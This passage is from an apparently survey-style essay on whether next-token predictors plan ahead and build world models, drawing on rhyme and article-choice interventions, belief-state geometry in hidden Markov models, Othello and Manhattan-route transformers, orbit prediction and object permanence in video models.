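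This is good evidence that the noun is available early, but weaker evidence that the noun determines the article. A hidden state that is about to produce "an" implies that the next word starts with a vowel sound, however the model arrived at "an". The map could have learned that link, and then changing the "vowel sound" direction would amount to changing the article. This is most likely in late layers, where the effect was strongest. Switching off the features for "accountant" is a more direct test. Kim and Lee also used only passages where the model's first choice was right for both the article and the noun, so the 90% applies to fairly predictable nouns.

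That selection may help explain why models with 1 to 3 billion parameters did so well here, while Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion never chose "an". *What's the plan?* also found that steering towards a different answer shifted the articles in all 23 models it tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. There is probably no single size at which this kind of planning begins, because the noun can influence the article weakly long before that influence is strong enough to overcome the preference for "a".

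### Rhyming couplets

A rhyme is a harder test because the model has to write most of a line before it reaches the rhyming word. In Anthropic's "rabbit" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model completed a couplet about a carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Interventions on these features changed the ending only when the researchers made them at the line break.

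The same features influenced words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features related to comparisons, which made "like" more probable several words before "rabbit". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison in it.

The researchers then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem, whose first line was about moonlight, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The 70% figure is based only on the last word, so it measures forward planning, while the evidence for backward planning comes from individual lines like these.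 The researchers also found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen-3 works differently. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieved the sound it had to match.

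The researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the paper's definition of forward planning. The middle of the second line also changed, by more than random variation would explain.

To test whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model finish each while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the changed words had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the changed line, but it did so about equally often from both. An intervention can therefore disturb the words before a rhyme without making them fit it, so a change in the middle of a line is not enough to show backward planning.

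*What's the plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion. To steer a model towards a rhyme, the researchers averaged its hidden states over 85 lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. They then tested whether the model could recover the rhyme from a line it had written, without the line before it or its own last word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", for instance, the model succeeded if it supplied "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick". All 23 models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the model towards a new rhyme, it recovered that rhyme almost as often as it recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines.

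Both papers tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement must come at least partly from the methods. The rule for finding rhyme features in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* missed many of them, which may have weakened the intervention. The averages in *What's the plan?* may capture more than rhyme. Lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" also have related subjects, so adding their average could make the model write about light, and a line about light can easily end in "light" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme.

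A model could also pass the test in *What's the plan?* by preparing only the last few words of a line, and this may be most of what happens. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, the units that carry information from one position to another. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect on the choice of a word partway through the second line. The heads attended to the end of the first line from every position in the second, but they usually affected the output only near the end of the second line.

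### Holding a plan or looking back

*What's the plan?* counts it as forward planning when changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. But the model has to rhyme with that word, so the rhyme would change even if the model looked back at the word only when the rhyme was due. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme after reading the word.

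Ma and Rui compared what probes could read at the line break with what the models used. They trained the probes to predict the last word of the second line, about eight tokens later. Their probes on ordinary text had failed at that distance. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the rhyme clearly more accurately at the line break than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

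They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at the best single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. No other model showed a clear effect. The contrast is just as sharp when they replaced the states at all layers at once:

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's states | New rhyme after replacing the line break's states |
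|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the last word lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gained influence. Five attention heads carried nearly all of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between them. But Ma and Rui got the same pattern across the three largest models when they repeated the test with averaged states and many more prompts.

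*What's the plan?* likewise found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and also in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone doesn't explain which models store a usable rhyme there, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than either. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. All the Gemma-3 models, unlike Qwen3 and Llama-3, treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, yet the smaller ones show no effect.

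In the other models, the line break may pick up the rhyme because it attends to the word before it, without any later position using that information. Later positions may also read it but rely on the original word when the two conflict. Models can have more than one route to the same information. *What's the plan?* found that Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when attention to only the last word or only the line break was blocked, but mostly couldn't when both were blocked. The failure to redirect a rhyme from the line break therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on the information there, though it may still use it.

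### Planning in prose and code

Most text, unlike rhyming verse, doesn't signal in advance that a line should end with a particular kind of word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether models can plan in prose by boosting features that promote a specific word, such as "night" or "dream", while the models continued children's stories. The researchers looked for continuations that contained the word, made sense up to that point and had changed to accommodate it. For example, one character "had a recurring dream", and another "saw a cat in the night".

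Larger models did this more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions only about 10% of the time. The preparation usually covered a short phrase. The experiment tested what a model does when researchers impose a word on it, which may differ from what it does without that intervention.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, searched for plans that models form without any such prompting. To meet their criteria, a feature had to promote a particular later token, and suppressing the feature had to change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. When they gave Gemma-2-2B the couplet about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about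 to write that word.

Nainani and colleagues found more planning in short Python programs. The instruction-tuned version of the model appeared to plan in 13 of 60 tasks and to improvise in 11, while the results for the other 36 were unclear. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. As the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

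The requirement about the next token makes these results hard to interpret. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place left for the "1". A feature that influenced only the choice between a comma and a bracket would therefore also remove the "1" from the program. It could pass both tests if it happened to promote "1" too.

Another of their examples suggests that such false positives occur. The task was to find the n-th tetrahedral number, and the program needed a "2" in its formula. The earliest feature they identified as planning for this "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find". The model had not yet read "tetrahedral" at that point, so the feature can't have represented a plan for that formula. It might reflect something common to many programming tasks. Features closer to the formula may still be real plans, but the criteria don't separate them from features like this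 one.

Even if we accept all these cases, the plans extend only from one token to about a line ahead. No one has tried a comparable intervention on a phrase like "Still to come" to see whether it shifts the timing of a commercial break 120 words later.

### How much pretraining explains

Most of these experiments used models that had been trained further after learning to predict text. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained as an assistant, and the models in the main Qwen-3 experiments and all three of Kim and Lee's main models were instruction-tuned. This later training might have contributed to their plans, since reinforcement learning can reward an early word for its effect on later ones.

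*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* compares the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with their base versions, which had not had the later training. The base models did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, they recognised more of the cases that needed "an". The instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are", and only they scored high on "is". The base models could do the subtraction but often failed to match the verb to the result.

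The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, since the sentences with "an" resemble ordinary text and later training puts more emphasis on mathematics. This seems reasonable, and it means later training isn't necessary for success on the simplest planning task. But the comparison covers only the models' answers, not the experiments in which the researchers switched planning features off or boosted them, so it doesn't establish that the base models get the article right in the same way.

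The evidence for rhymes is more direct. *What's the plan?* found that changing the hidden state at the line break redirected the rhyme in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Pretraining alone can therefore produce a representation of a coming rhyme that the model later uses. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on the paper's measures of planning, but they also rhymed more often, and the two are correlated. Their higher scores may partly reflect that they write couplets more reliably when asked.

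Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned version had improvised, but only seven of the 13 in which it had planned. The tuned version was bound to score 100% because they had selected tasks it could solve, and the planning tasks may have been harder. Their examination of the base model's features is more informative. On the tetrahedral numbers, some features promoted the correct "2" and others promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form, although this conclusion depends on the same criteria for what counts as a plan.

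It isn't surprising that pretraining can produce some of this behaviour. Of the 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 23% call for "an". A model that assigned "an" a probability of 23% every time would have an average loss of 0.78 bits on the article, while one that predicted the correct noun with certainty would have no loss. Predicting a later word also helps in verse, though less. A poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" may write "like a starving" to lead up to it, so a model that has predicted the ending can predict those words better.

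*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct article before its next prediction. When the model generates its own text, the wrong article stays in the text it must continue. After a wrong article, even the best Qwen-3 models produced the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time, which resulted in ungrammatical phrases such as "a accountant". Reinforcement learning on the model's own text could penalise both the wrong article and the later errors it causes.

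Researchers could test this by repeating the same interventions on one model at the end of pretraining and after each later stage. If reinforcement learning adds to backward planning, changing the planned word should increasingly affect the words that lead up to it, even among couplets that rhyme equally well. This test would not show whether the base model's representation began as pre-caching. To find that out, researchers would have to train a model on verse without the training signal from later tokens and see whether a usable rhyme still appears at the line break.

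## Test worlds whose true state is known

In an artificial world, researchers write the program that produces the training sequences, so they know the world's true state at every step and can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe about it. They can also identify the parts of that state that don't affect the next token and check whether a model trained only on next-token loss represents them anyway. Researchers who look for plans in verse or code have to guess what the model might be representing, such as the next rhyme.

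### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between a few states and emits a token with each move, and an observer sees only the tokens. One of their examples repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit, so it has three states, one for each place in the cycle.

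Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out their place in the sequence from the digits. After "01", only one place is possible, and a random digit comes next. After "10", two places are equally likely: either the 0 was the random digit and another 0 follows, or the 1 was the random digit and another 1 follows. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either history. The digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 following "10". As with the sequences ACA and BCB, grouping the histories only by their next-digit probabilities would lose this difference.

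An ideal observer keeps a probability for each state and revises it with every token. If η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix giving the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x, the new row is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. When there are three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The beliefs that an observer can reach form a pattern in the triangle. Shai and colleagues predicted that the same pattern would appear in a trained model's hidden states (together, the hidden states at one position make up what researchers call the residual stream).

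For a process called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the pattern is a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the model's top hidden state for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the ideal beliefs. The pattern in that plane closely resembled the fractal. The resemblance emerged gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

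This is strong evidence that the model's states follow the ideal beliefs, but only weak evidence that the model looks ahead. In Mess3, different beliefs always give different next-token probabilities, so the immediate loss alone rewards telling them apart.

Another process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the third depends on it. An ideal observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about the state of the process, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the model's representations of these beliefs were. The distances closely matched those between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not those between the next-bit probabilities (0.31). The model therefore represented differences between beliefs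 even when they didn't affect the probabilities for the next bit.

The researchers found the full pattern only when they joined the hidden states from all the layers at a position. It makes sense that the top layer alone didn't contain it, because the top hidden state feeds only the current prediction. A linear map also might not have worked. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. In their own experiments they only read the hidden states, so the results don't establish that the model uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

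### How much comes from training

A regression can also find beliefs that did not come from training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained 15 two-layer transformers on sequences from four-state processes until each came within 0.02 of the ideal loss per token. He then ran the same regression on identical transformers with random weights. When the tokens gave moderately clear evidence about the state, the regression's estimates diverged from the ideal beliefs by an average of 0.0246 for the trained models and 0.0247 for the untrained ones. A regression on only the last four tokens did better than either, at 0.0114.

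The recent tokens alone seem to have been enough to work out most of the belief in these processes, and even random weights pass recent tokens on in a readable form. A high score for reading beliefs is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained model for comparison, though this doesn't overturn the result on Mess3, where the fractal sharpened as training went on. Interventions gave better evidence. When the tokens were most informative, replacing a hidden state with the average for another state of the process moved the model's output towards the right probabilities for that state, while using the wrong average moved it further away.

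Testing a model on cases left out of its training is another way to find out what it learned. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 models with 4,051 parameters each on groups of three symbols. One symbol gives a cause, which is equally likely to be plus or minus. The other two give effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. The order is random, so both effects sometimes come before the cause. If p is 0.8, one plus effect makes a plus cause 80% likely, two make it about 94% likely, and one plus and one minus leave it at 50%.

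The models learned three sets of symbols, with p at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set, the researchers never trained them to predict the cause after seeing both effects. The models still predicted the cause far better than a random baseline, although their error was about ten times their average error over all positions. Their hidden states contained a direction that represented the evidence about the cause, and changing this representation shifted the predictions in line with Bayes' rule. The models appear to have learned a general way of combining evidence that they could apply to a combination they had not seen.

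Tracking many facts at once can require many dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side and turned each combination of their outputs into a single token, giving a vocabulary of 432 tokens plus a start marker. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, so a model that tracked the processes separately would need only 10 dimensions, while one that tracked every joint possibility would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

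The models' hidden states settled at about 10 dimensions, and results were similar in a wider model with room for all 242. The researchers then made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost some predictive information. The models still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later. This suggests how a model could track many facts about a situation without running out of dimensions, at least when the facts are nearly independent.

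These two experiments don't test whether a model keeps information that is useful only later. In the five-process experiment, each belief again corresponds to one set of probabilities for the next output. In the cause-and-effect experiment, evidence about the cause helps predict the next symbol.

### The Othello board

The board game Othello is a larger test world, where many facts are irrelevant to the next token for a while. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. A transcript lists only the squares played. No later token names a disc's square, but the disc stays on the board, so a model that keeps track of it is doing something a little like object permanence. The disc may change colour several times and can affect which moves are legal.

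In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on game transcripts without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its hidden states. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers searched for a change to the hidden states that would change the probes' output to a slightly different position, as the forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains. When they made this change while the model was running, the model predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

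Later work found a simpler representation of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board if it labels each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". These labels match the rules of the game, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on which are black. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that the accuracy of this kind of probe rises from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in all seven language models they trained on Othello.

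These averages mix squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't. Rofin and colleagues measured the two groups separately in a transformer trained on random games. Linear probes were less accurate on the irrelevant squares at every layer, and the gap widened in later layers. Their accuracy on the irrelevant squares was still better than chance.

To find out why, the researchers split the training signal into the direct, pre-cached and shared parts they had used on simpler tasks. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part contributed, over all of training, to representing a square. A positive number means the part helped.

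| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the prediction at the same position | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached, from later predictions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared, through weights used elsewhere | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All parts together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The immediate prediction had no clear effect on the model's knowledge of the irrelevant squares. Later predictions made a small pre-cached contribution, so preparation for later moves accounts for some of that knowledge. Shared weights probably contributed more. A square that is irrelevant now may decide whether a move is legal a few turns later, so much of what the model knows about irrelevant squares seems to be a by-product of computations that help with the next move at other points in the game.

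### Legal steps without a coherent map

A model's legal moves are weak evidence that it represents the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven very tall columns until every column is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

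Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that examine more than the next token. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, samples continuations that the model allows after one, and checks that it also allows them after the other. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies continuations that are legal after only one of them. In the main experiments, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

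Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a street network with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and then a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. They also tested how the models handled detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one.

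| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A probe could also read the current intersection from the hidden states at least 91% of the time in all three models. Yet when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it included streets with physically impossible orientations. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

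The two models trained on shortest routes often couldn't tell different places apart, and they broke down when a detour took them off their route. The random-walk model could tell places apart and still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were detours. But it often treated two histories leading to the same place as if they led to different places.

The compression test is strict, though, because a model fails a case if even one token in any of 30 sampled continuations has a probability just above 1% after one history and just below it after the other. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score was 0.79 and its distinction recall was 0.97. The model's map was probably more coherent than a score of 0.50 suggests, but still not very coherent.

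Training rewarded the other two models less for learning the whole map. A legal turn that leads away from the destination almost never appears in a collection of shortest routes, so the next-token loss rewards giving it a low probability. A detour then puts the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data. The routes come from a complete map, but they give the model little opportunity to learn the parts that shortest routes don't use.

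Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in two Othello models from Li and colleagues' study. The model trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00, and it produced valid games despite frequent detours. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When 10% of its moves were random detours, only 5% of its games were valid.

Championship players avoid many legal moves, but Yuan and Søgaard's championship dataset is also much smaller, with about 133,000 games compared with 23.8 million in the synthetic one. Either difference could explain the gap. The Manhattan results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. The model trained on altered shortest routes saw more than ten times as many sequences as the one trained on exact shortest routes, yet it did about equally badly on detours.

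### Merging positions that differ only later

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked how a model generalises when it learns something new. Suppose a model organises Othello games by board position. If it learns from a few examples that one position has the label 1, it should give that label to every other sequence of moves that leads to the same position. It should not automatically give the label to different positions.

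The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, assigning a random label to each position, and trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset. They scored how consistently the copies labeled the same position and how well they separated different positions. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer trained on Othello chose a legal top move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 for consistency and 0.624 for separation. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves had made the model worse at separating positions.

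The model tended to merge different positions that had the same legal next moves. Its score for separating different positions was 0.458 when their legal next moves were the same and 0.625 when they weren't. All five types of model the researchers tested showed a gap in this direction.

Merging such positions doesn't have to hurt prediction. In a random game, two positions with the same legal moves have the same next-token probabilities, so a transformer can treat them alike until a later move makes their legal moves differ. It can then look back at the list of moves and work out the difference.

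The recurrent networks in the study showed the same pattern, but more than 99% of their top moves were legal. Because a recurrent network can't look back at earlier moves, they must still have carried much of the information that separates the merged positions. The test therefore probably measures which differences a model picks up first from 100 examples, rather than which it has lost. Another of Vafa and colleagues' results supports this interpretation. When they trained models to identify which player had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

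Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for the merging. The direct part of the training signal strengthens only the representations of squares that affect the next legal moves. Those squares are easier to read from the hidden states, so a model adapting to a small new dataset would plausibly rely on them first.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In one test from their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed.

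Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, the program found a different nonsensical formula, such as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to the correct law every time.

Part of this is unsurprising, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A model that predicts positions therefore gains almost nothing by representing that mass, and has almost no evidence from which to infer it. But the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the extra training, so that the model only had to work out the effect of distance, and it still failed.

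*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the failure to the rounding. A transformer starts with unrelated vectors for neighbouring coordinate values and has to learn which values are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, a linear map could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86, and the fine detail was scrambled. Without an accurate map of space, the model could not calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

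Liu and colleagues trained new models on simpler orbits, using exact coordinates and adding noise to the past positions so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. When a model's context held only the last two positions, a probe could read the force from its hidden states with an R² of about 0.999. When the context held 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could read the size and shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The models with longer contexts also predicted the orbits more accurately.

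Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces, and an ellipse can represent the state of this small world well. Because Liu and colleagues kept the sun's pull the same in every orbit, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its velocity, and its position and velocity determine the ellipse. A model that doesn't represent Newton's variables may therefore still have a world model that contains everything needed to predict the orbit. But it may lack a rule that carries over to other problems, which is what Vafa and colleagues were testing for. Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they didn't establish whether their two-position model would do better on such problems.

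### From small worlds to text

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor.

In the 2024 study, researchers gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements open and asked whether further statements could be true. It answered consistently on all the sampled statements in only 21% of cases, and the eight models ranged from 8% to 53%. These models are several generations old by late 2026, so the scores are not a guide to current systems, but they illustrate that a model can solve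 a problem without treating equivalent descriptions of it as equivalent.

The successes in small worlds may not carry over to text either. In their first study, Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens. They point out that for natural language, a complete set of beliefs would have more dimensions than a hidden state, so a model would have to compress it and lose some information. Tracking facts separately would take much less room, but the facts in a story are often connected. For example, a character who leaves the house may take the coat, the keys and the car.

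Random Othello games also cover their world unusually well. Every legal move is equally likely, so the model is trained on many unusual positions. Ordinary text covers its world less well because writers choose what to mention, much as championship players choose good moves, and leave out most of what could have happened. The Othello and Manhattan results suggest that language models will represent facts best when those facts often affect the wording soon afterwards, and less reliably when they matter rarely or much later. They also suggest that fluent text about familiar situations is poor evidence of how coherent the underlying representation is, and that unusual situations, like detours, are a better test.

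*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) makes an artificial world that is closer to ordinary text. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 documents while he pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions at every token. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the direction changed to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the documents, without giving it the directions.

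A linear map from the new model's hidden states matched the beliefs of an ideal observer with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which knew exactly how each direction changed Gemma's probabilities. Guessing would be right about 12% of the time. A control model, trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, had an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction from the wording. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 difference between the models to knowledge of how the direction moves around the ring. Consistent with this, the two models did equally well before the first change of direction, when that knowledge doesn't help.

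The model's hidden states also reflected the order of the directions around the ring. Jerpelea averaged the hidden states for each direction, using only text from before the first change, and checked how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, whereas in the control model it ranked near the middle.

This is good evidence that next-token training can recover a hidden variable from realistic text, and some of the rules for how it changes. But the planted variable slightly changes the probabilities at every token, so tracking it brings an immediate reward, unlike tracking a fact that matters only 100 tokens later.

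## Object permanence in models that predict what comes next

When a ball in a video rolls behind a screen, the next frame looks the same whether the ball is still rolling, has stopped or no longer exists. A second later, the ball either comes out on the far side or doesn't, and a model that has kept track of it will predict that frame better. This is the standard argument that prediction should teach object permanence.

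The argument holds for a perfect predictor, which has to distinguish any pasts that lead to different futures. How much a real model gains by remembering the ball depends on how often hidden objects reappear in its training clips and what else it could improve instead.

### How much remembering is worth

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an NVIDIA model that predicts video one token at a time, on natural footage. Its average loss was 5.5 nats per token, or about 8 bits. At the resolution they used, about a second of video takes up 256 tokens, so the loss is roughly 2,000 bits per second of video.

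Suppose a ball comes out from behind a screen half the time. A model that knows these odds but has forgotten whether there was a ball loses 1 extra bit when the ball does or doesn't appear. That is one part in 2,000 of that second's loss, and if only one second in 100 contains such a moment, it is one part in 200,000 of the total. Much of the 2,000 bits is detail that no model could predict, so the ball accounts for a larger share of the loss that the model could use its capacity to reduce than these ratios suggest. Still, most of the loss a video model can reduce comes from things that are visible.

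The reward also disappears if the training clip ends before the ball comes back. If the ball comes back within the clip, a transformer can use the frames from before it disappeared to compute only then where the ball should be.

Reappearance can nevertheless be a sufficient training signal if the model's design helps. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a type of model that gives each object in a video its own "slot", a vector that follows the object from frame to frame. When an object goes out of sight, these models normally overwrite its slot with whatever now occupies its place. The new system detects the disappearance, freezes the part of the slot that describes the object's appearance, and lets another part keep estimating its position. It learns to estimate that position only from where the object reappears.

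In rendered scenes filmed by a fixed camera, the system returned objects to their own slots after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the system it was based on. The researchers had to lengthen the training clips from four frames to eight so that one clip could include both a disappearance and the reappearance after it. The result supports the idea that reappearances can teach a model where hidden things go, but the researchers built in the rule that a hidden object keeps its identity. A general video predictor would have to learn that rule.

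### Looking times and early networks

Psychologists study object permanence in infants by measuring how long they look at different events. An infant watches an object go out of sight and then sees either a possible outcome or an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through the place where the hidden one should be. If infants look longer at the impossible outcome, psychologists infer that the infants expected the hidden object to still be there. The psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that infants developed this expectation gradually through their own actions. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments that found the expectation by about 3.5 months of age.

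In 1997 Munakata and colleagues showed how prediction could produce such a result. They trained small recurrent networks to predict the next moment of simple scenes in which a screen hid an object and later revealed it, and the networks gradually came to represent the object while it was hidden. The two main weaknesses in the argument didn't apply here, because the scenes contained little else to predict and a recurrent network can't go back to earlier frames.

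Researchers have adapted the infant test for video models by comparing a model's prediction error on possible and impossible videos. A larger error on the impossible video counts as surprise. But an object that suddenly vanishes or jumps may also raise the error for other reasons, such as an unusual amount of movement. Xie and Alanwar found this problem with films of magic tricks, where the error of the video model V-JEPA 2 followed the amount of movement and not the moments that people found surprising. They therefore looked for a more direct way to measure what a model predicts is behind the screen.

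### What each kind of model learns to predict

The models in these studies have different objectives, and only one of those objectives matches the argument exactly.

| Model | What it learns to predict | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Features of the hidden parts of a clip | The visible parts, both earlier and later |
| VideoMAE | Pixels of the hidden parts of a clip | The visible parts, both earlier and later |
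| Cosmos-Predict1 | The next video token | Earlier tokens only |
| Diffusion video generators | A clean clip, given a noisy one | Usually all the noisy frames at once |

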